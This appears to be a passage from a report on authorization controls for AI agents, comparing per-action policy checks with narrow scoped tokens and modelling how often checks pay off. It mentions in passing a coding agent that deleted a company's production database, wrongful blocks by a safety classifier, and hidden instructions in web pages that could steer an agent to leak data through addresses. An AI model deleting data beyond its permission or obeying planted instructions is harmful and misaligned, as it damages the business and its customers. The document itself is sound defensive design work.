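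In *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI*, Phil Windley argues that every action an agent proposes should be checked against policy before it is carried out. He would give an agent authority for only one purpose and a limited time. The same action can suit one purpose but not another, so a token issued in advance can't determine by itself whether the action should be allowed. Each proposed action goes to a policy engine, and any refusal goes back to the model, which makes a new plan.

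A tool call doesn't show its purpose, though, and a purpose the model generates could be false. The policy engine needs a record of the purpose that the model can't write, such as the task the manager started at 10:00.

Surapani and colleagues reach a similar position in a review of 89 sources, which excluded vendors' marketing. They treat both reads and payments as authorization questions, while accepting that the consequences differ. They say the main unsolved problems are checks while the agent is running and limits on the combined effect of many actions.

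Companies that sell such checks are more emphatic. Okta, an identity software company, calls real-time policy authorization "the only viable path forward", arguing that an agent can carry out 5,000 operations a minute, compared with 50 for a typical application. PlainID, which sells authorization software, calls for authorization decisions throughout an agent's activity in its *10 Core Design Principles for Securing Agentic AI*. 1Password, which sells password and credential management, also favours continuous authorization. *AI agents expose the gap between identity and authority* (McConvey, 2026) reports a similar focus at two other vendors, Darwinium and Raonsecure.

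Okta's figure of 5,000 operations a minute also shows a difficulty with its position. An agent that works through them one at a time spends 12 ms on each. If it also waits 50 ms for a check before each one, it completes fewer than 1,000 a minute. A company that wants both the speed and the checks needs a decision point very close to the service.

Bucci and colleagues prefer narrow credentials. They want each request to carry a chain of delegations proving that it is authorized, so the service doesn't have to look up the requester. This helps most when a request goes from one organisation to another. The courier's tracking service could verify a request from the shop's agent without giving the agent an account or consulting the shop's policy. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which publishes their draft, develops standards in this field and so has a stake in the approach.

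SpruceID, which sells digital identity software, argued in comments to the US government's standards agency that narrow capabilities limit the damage from prompt injection.

The two positions are closer than they look. Bucci and colleagues also want the service to verify each request and enforce policy during the run, and Windley's agents start with a limited scope and duration. The positions differ mainly on how much of the authorization decision a request can contain. A request can include the $100 limit, but not a decision the manager makes later.

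### A limit that only shrinks

*Why Real-Time Authorization Is Best For Agentic AI* (Archer, 2026) combines checks when access is granted with checks before each action. The agent has no access between tasks. At the start of each task, it gets a short-lived token for low-risk operations, and the service that receives the token also applies its own policy. For a high-risk operation, the service requires the agent to request a new token with a wider scope, which usually needs a person's approval. The authorization server can consult the same decision point when it issues a token as the service does when it receives one.

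VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026) also recommends granting narrow permissions and authorizing individual actions. Cisco, which sells identity products, sponsored the article. According to Enterprise Security Tech, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners calls for tightly scoped privileges and continuous verification.

A combined design is safest if the token sets the outer limit and later checks can only remove permissions:

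```
allowed now = token's limits ∩ current policy ∩ current facts
```

An action has to satisfy all three conditions. Suppose the agent's first twenty refunds were $80 each, and the shop has a daily budget of $2,000:

| After applying | What the agent may still refund |
|---|---|
| The token from 10:00 | Forty orders at up to $100 each, so $4,000 at most |
| The refund history | The twenty orders not yet refunded, so $2,000 at most |
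| The daily budget | $400 in total |
| The manager's withdrawal at 10:30 | Nothing |

If a faulty decision point approved every request, the payment service would still enforce the token's limits, so the shop could lose no more than $4,000. If somebody mistakenly changed the policy to allow $500 refunds, the token would still block those refunds.

The drawback is that a legitimate $500 refund needs a new grant. Zhou and Zhang point out that a user can delegate only part of their own authority, within the organisation's policy. So the manager can't approve a refund the shop forbids her to make. The new grant should cover only that refund, because a wider token for the rest of the run would raise the limit on everything else.

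### NIST's work on agent identity and authorization

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) favours elements of both approaches but is still working out how they apply to agents. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent identity.

Earlier that month, NIST had already asked for comments on a project to build working examples from commercial products at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. In the proposal, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to limit an agent's privileges when nobody can fully predict its actions, whether policies can change when it gains new tools, and how it can prove its authority for a specific action. The standards they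 are considering include OAuth, the Model Context Protocol and Next Generation Access Control, which can update a policy when an event occurs. The project would start with agents inside companies and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August, draws on the comments. It recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials, each limited to particular services, and cites AuthZEN as a way to consult external decision points. It warns about approval fatigue, and also that an agent with strictly limited access may still exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential. The post doesn't specify how often a system should check an agent's permissions. Several readers replied that the harder problem is knowing whether an agent is still authorized as its work changes, although some were promoting their own products.

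On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. A second blog post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October. The programme entry for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), reports more than 600 formal responses to the February paper and still describes the demonstration project as planned.

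### How often is a fresh check worth its cost?

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry guide, classifies agents' capabilities by risk. A simple calculation can turn such a classification into an interval between permission checks. The rule below is this report's own illustration, not a published standard.

The rule applies only to fresh lookups of facts that can change. A service can check the limits written in a token with almost no extra work, so it should do that for every action.

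Suppose each lookup costs *c*, the chance that somebody withdraws permission during any one action is *r*, and each unauthorized action costs *L*. The system looks up the permission once every *n* actions, which costs *c/n* per action. If the withdrawal comes just after the first action in a group, the agent can take *n* − 1 unauthorized actions before the next lookup. If it comes after the last, the agent can take none. The average is (*n* − 1)/2, so:

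```
cost per action = c/n + rL(n − 1)/2

best n ≈ √(2c / (rL))
```

Setting the derivative of the cost with respect to *n* to zero gives the best interval. A longer interval saves lookups but allows more unauthorized actions, and at the best *n* these two effects roughly cancel for a small change in either direction.

Let *c* be $0.001, which is the cost of a 50 ms wait if an hour of the agent's time is worth $72. Let *r* be 1 in 100,000. The table gives the expected cost per 1,000 actions:

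| Loss per unauthorized action | Check every action | Check every 10 | Check every 100 | Best *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.02 | 100 |
| $2 | $1.00 | $0.19 | $1.00 | 10 |
| $200 | $1.00 | $9.10 | $99.01 | 1 |

In the middle row, checking every action wastes as much money as checking too rarely. With these values of *c* and *r*, checking every action becomes the cheapest choice once the loss exceeds $100. The interval shrinks with the square root of the loss, so a loss 100 times larger makes it only 10 times shorter.

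### Where the rule misleads

A new system has no history from which to estimate *r*, the rate at which permissions are withdrawn. If the true rate is a hundred times higher than the designer assumed, the interval between checks is ten times too long and the total cost is about five times the minimum. A designer who can't estimate *r* should start with short intervals and lengthen them as evidence builds up.

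The rule also assumes that a withdrawal is unrelated to what the agent is doing. But managers often withdraw permission because something has gone wrong, as the shop's manager did when she noticed signs of fraud. The actions that follow are then worse than average, so *L* should be the loss from an action after a withdrawal rather than from a typical mistake. An attacker who knows the interval can start just after a check and get nine unauthorized actions at *n* = 10, twice the average.

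Agents that share a permission can fail together. If 100 agents each check their permission every ten actions and one decision withdraws it from all of them, they take about 450 unauthorized actions between them. The average cost per action stays the same, but the shop must absorb the losses all at once.

Averages are a poor guide to losses that a company could not survive. A one in a million chance of losing $100 million costs $100 on average, but a company that goes bankrupt gets no benefit from the other 999,999 outcomes. Some losses also happen in full on the first action, such as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database.

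Many checks catch more than withdrawn permissions. A check before a refund can also detect a second refund for the same lamp or an exhausted budget. Suppose the check would catch some other fault in a fraction *q* of actions, and each such fault costs *M*. Checking one action in *n* misses the rest of these faults:

```
cost per action = c/n + rL(n − 1)/2 + qM(1 − 1/n)
```

When *qM* is greater than *c*, this cost rises with *n*, so the system should check every action. For an $80 refund and a check that costs $0.001, *qM* is greater than *c* if more than one refund in 80,000 has a fault the check would catch.

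Wrongful refusals raise the cost of checking. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If each of those refusals cost $1 of somebody's time, they would add $0.004 to the cost of an average check, four times the cost of the 50 ms wait. For a check like this, better accuracy would save more than higher speed.

### Four actions, four arrangements

The rule gives a starting point, and the nature of each action determines the rest:

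| Action | Grant | Fresh check | Where | If the check is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk reading of public data | Read-only access to listed websites, with a cap on requests, for one day | Every 100 reads | Gateway on the shop's network | Continue until the grant runs out |
| Reading private records | Customers in today's queue, and only the fields the task needs | Every query, counting records | Customer database | Refuse new reads |
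| Refund | Forty named orders, up to $100 each, for one hour | Every refund | Payment service | Hold the refund and decide again later |
| Deleting a production database | None by default | Every request, with approval from two people | Database service | Refuse |

Suppose the agent compares prices on 50,000 public web pages. A 50 ms check before each read would add about 42 minutes, while a check every 100 reads would add 25 seconds. The gateway has to do the checking, because other companies' websites don't have the manager's instructions. If the decision point goes offline, the agent can carry on, because the likely loss is some wasted requests.

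Public pages can contain hidden instructions, and an agent could send information out by putting it in a web address. The gateway should therefore test every request against the list of sites, a check that needs no lookup. The agent should also not have access to private data during this task.

If an unauthorized disclosure of private records costs $20 per record, the rule calls for a check about every three records. But a single query can return 5,000 records, so the system has to count records instead of tool calls. It is simpler to check every query and limit how many records it can return. The database is the best place for this check, since the agent may reach the same records through several tools.

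Zhou and Zhang stress that permission to read a document does not include permission to send it to somebody else. The shop therefore needs another check where information leaves, such as the email service. If the decision point is offline, the agent can still draft replies from records it has already read. A hospital might instead let doctors override refusals, because refusing a doctor's agent could harm a patient. The hospital could then review each override.

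For the $80 refund, the basic rule gives an interval of 1.6. Checking every second refund instead of every one would save the shop a hundredth of a cent per refund. That saving disappears if even one refund in 80,000 is a duplicate or over budget, so the payment service should check them all. It should look up the manager's permission, the refund history and the remaining budget in the same step that creates the payment instruction.

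If the payment service can't complete this check, the customer can wait. The service should keep the request and make a new decision once the decision point is back, because the manager may have withdrawn permission during the outage. For a refund above $100, the agent needs the manager to approve a new grant for that one order.

A production database might be worth $1 million. With the same *r*, the expected loss per action from withdrawn permission is $10, or 10,000 times the cost of a check. The rule gives the shortest possible interval, one check per action. But it assumes that a check never approves the wrong request, which is unsafe with $1 million at stake. A coding agent should therefore have a credential that reaches only a development copy, as Replit arranged after its agent deleted SaaStr's data.

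When a company wants to delete an old production database, an administrator can issue a single-use permission that names the database and expires within minutes, after two people have approved it. The database service should confirm that nobody has ordered a freeze and that somebody has recently restored the backup successfully. It can then mark the database for deletion but keep the data for another week, so that the company can reverse a mistake. If any of these checks can't finish, the service should refuse the deletion, since waiting only means storing the data for a few more days.
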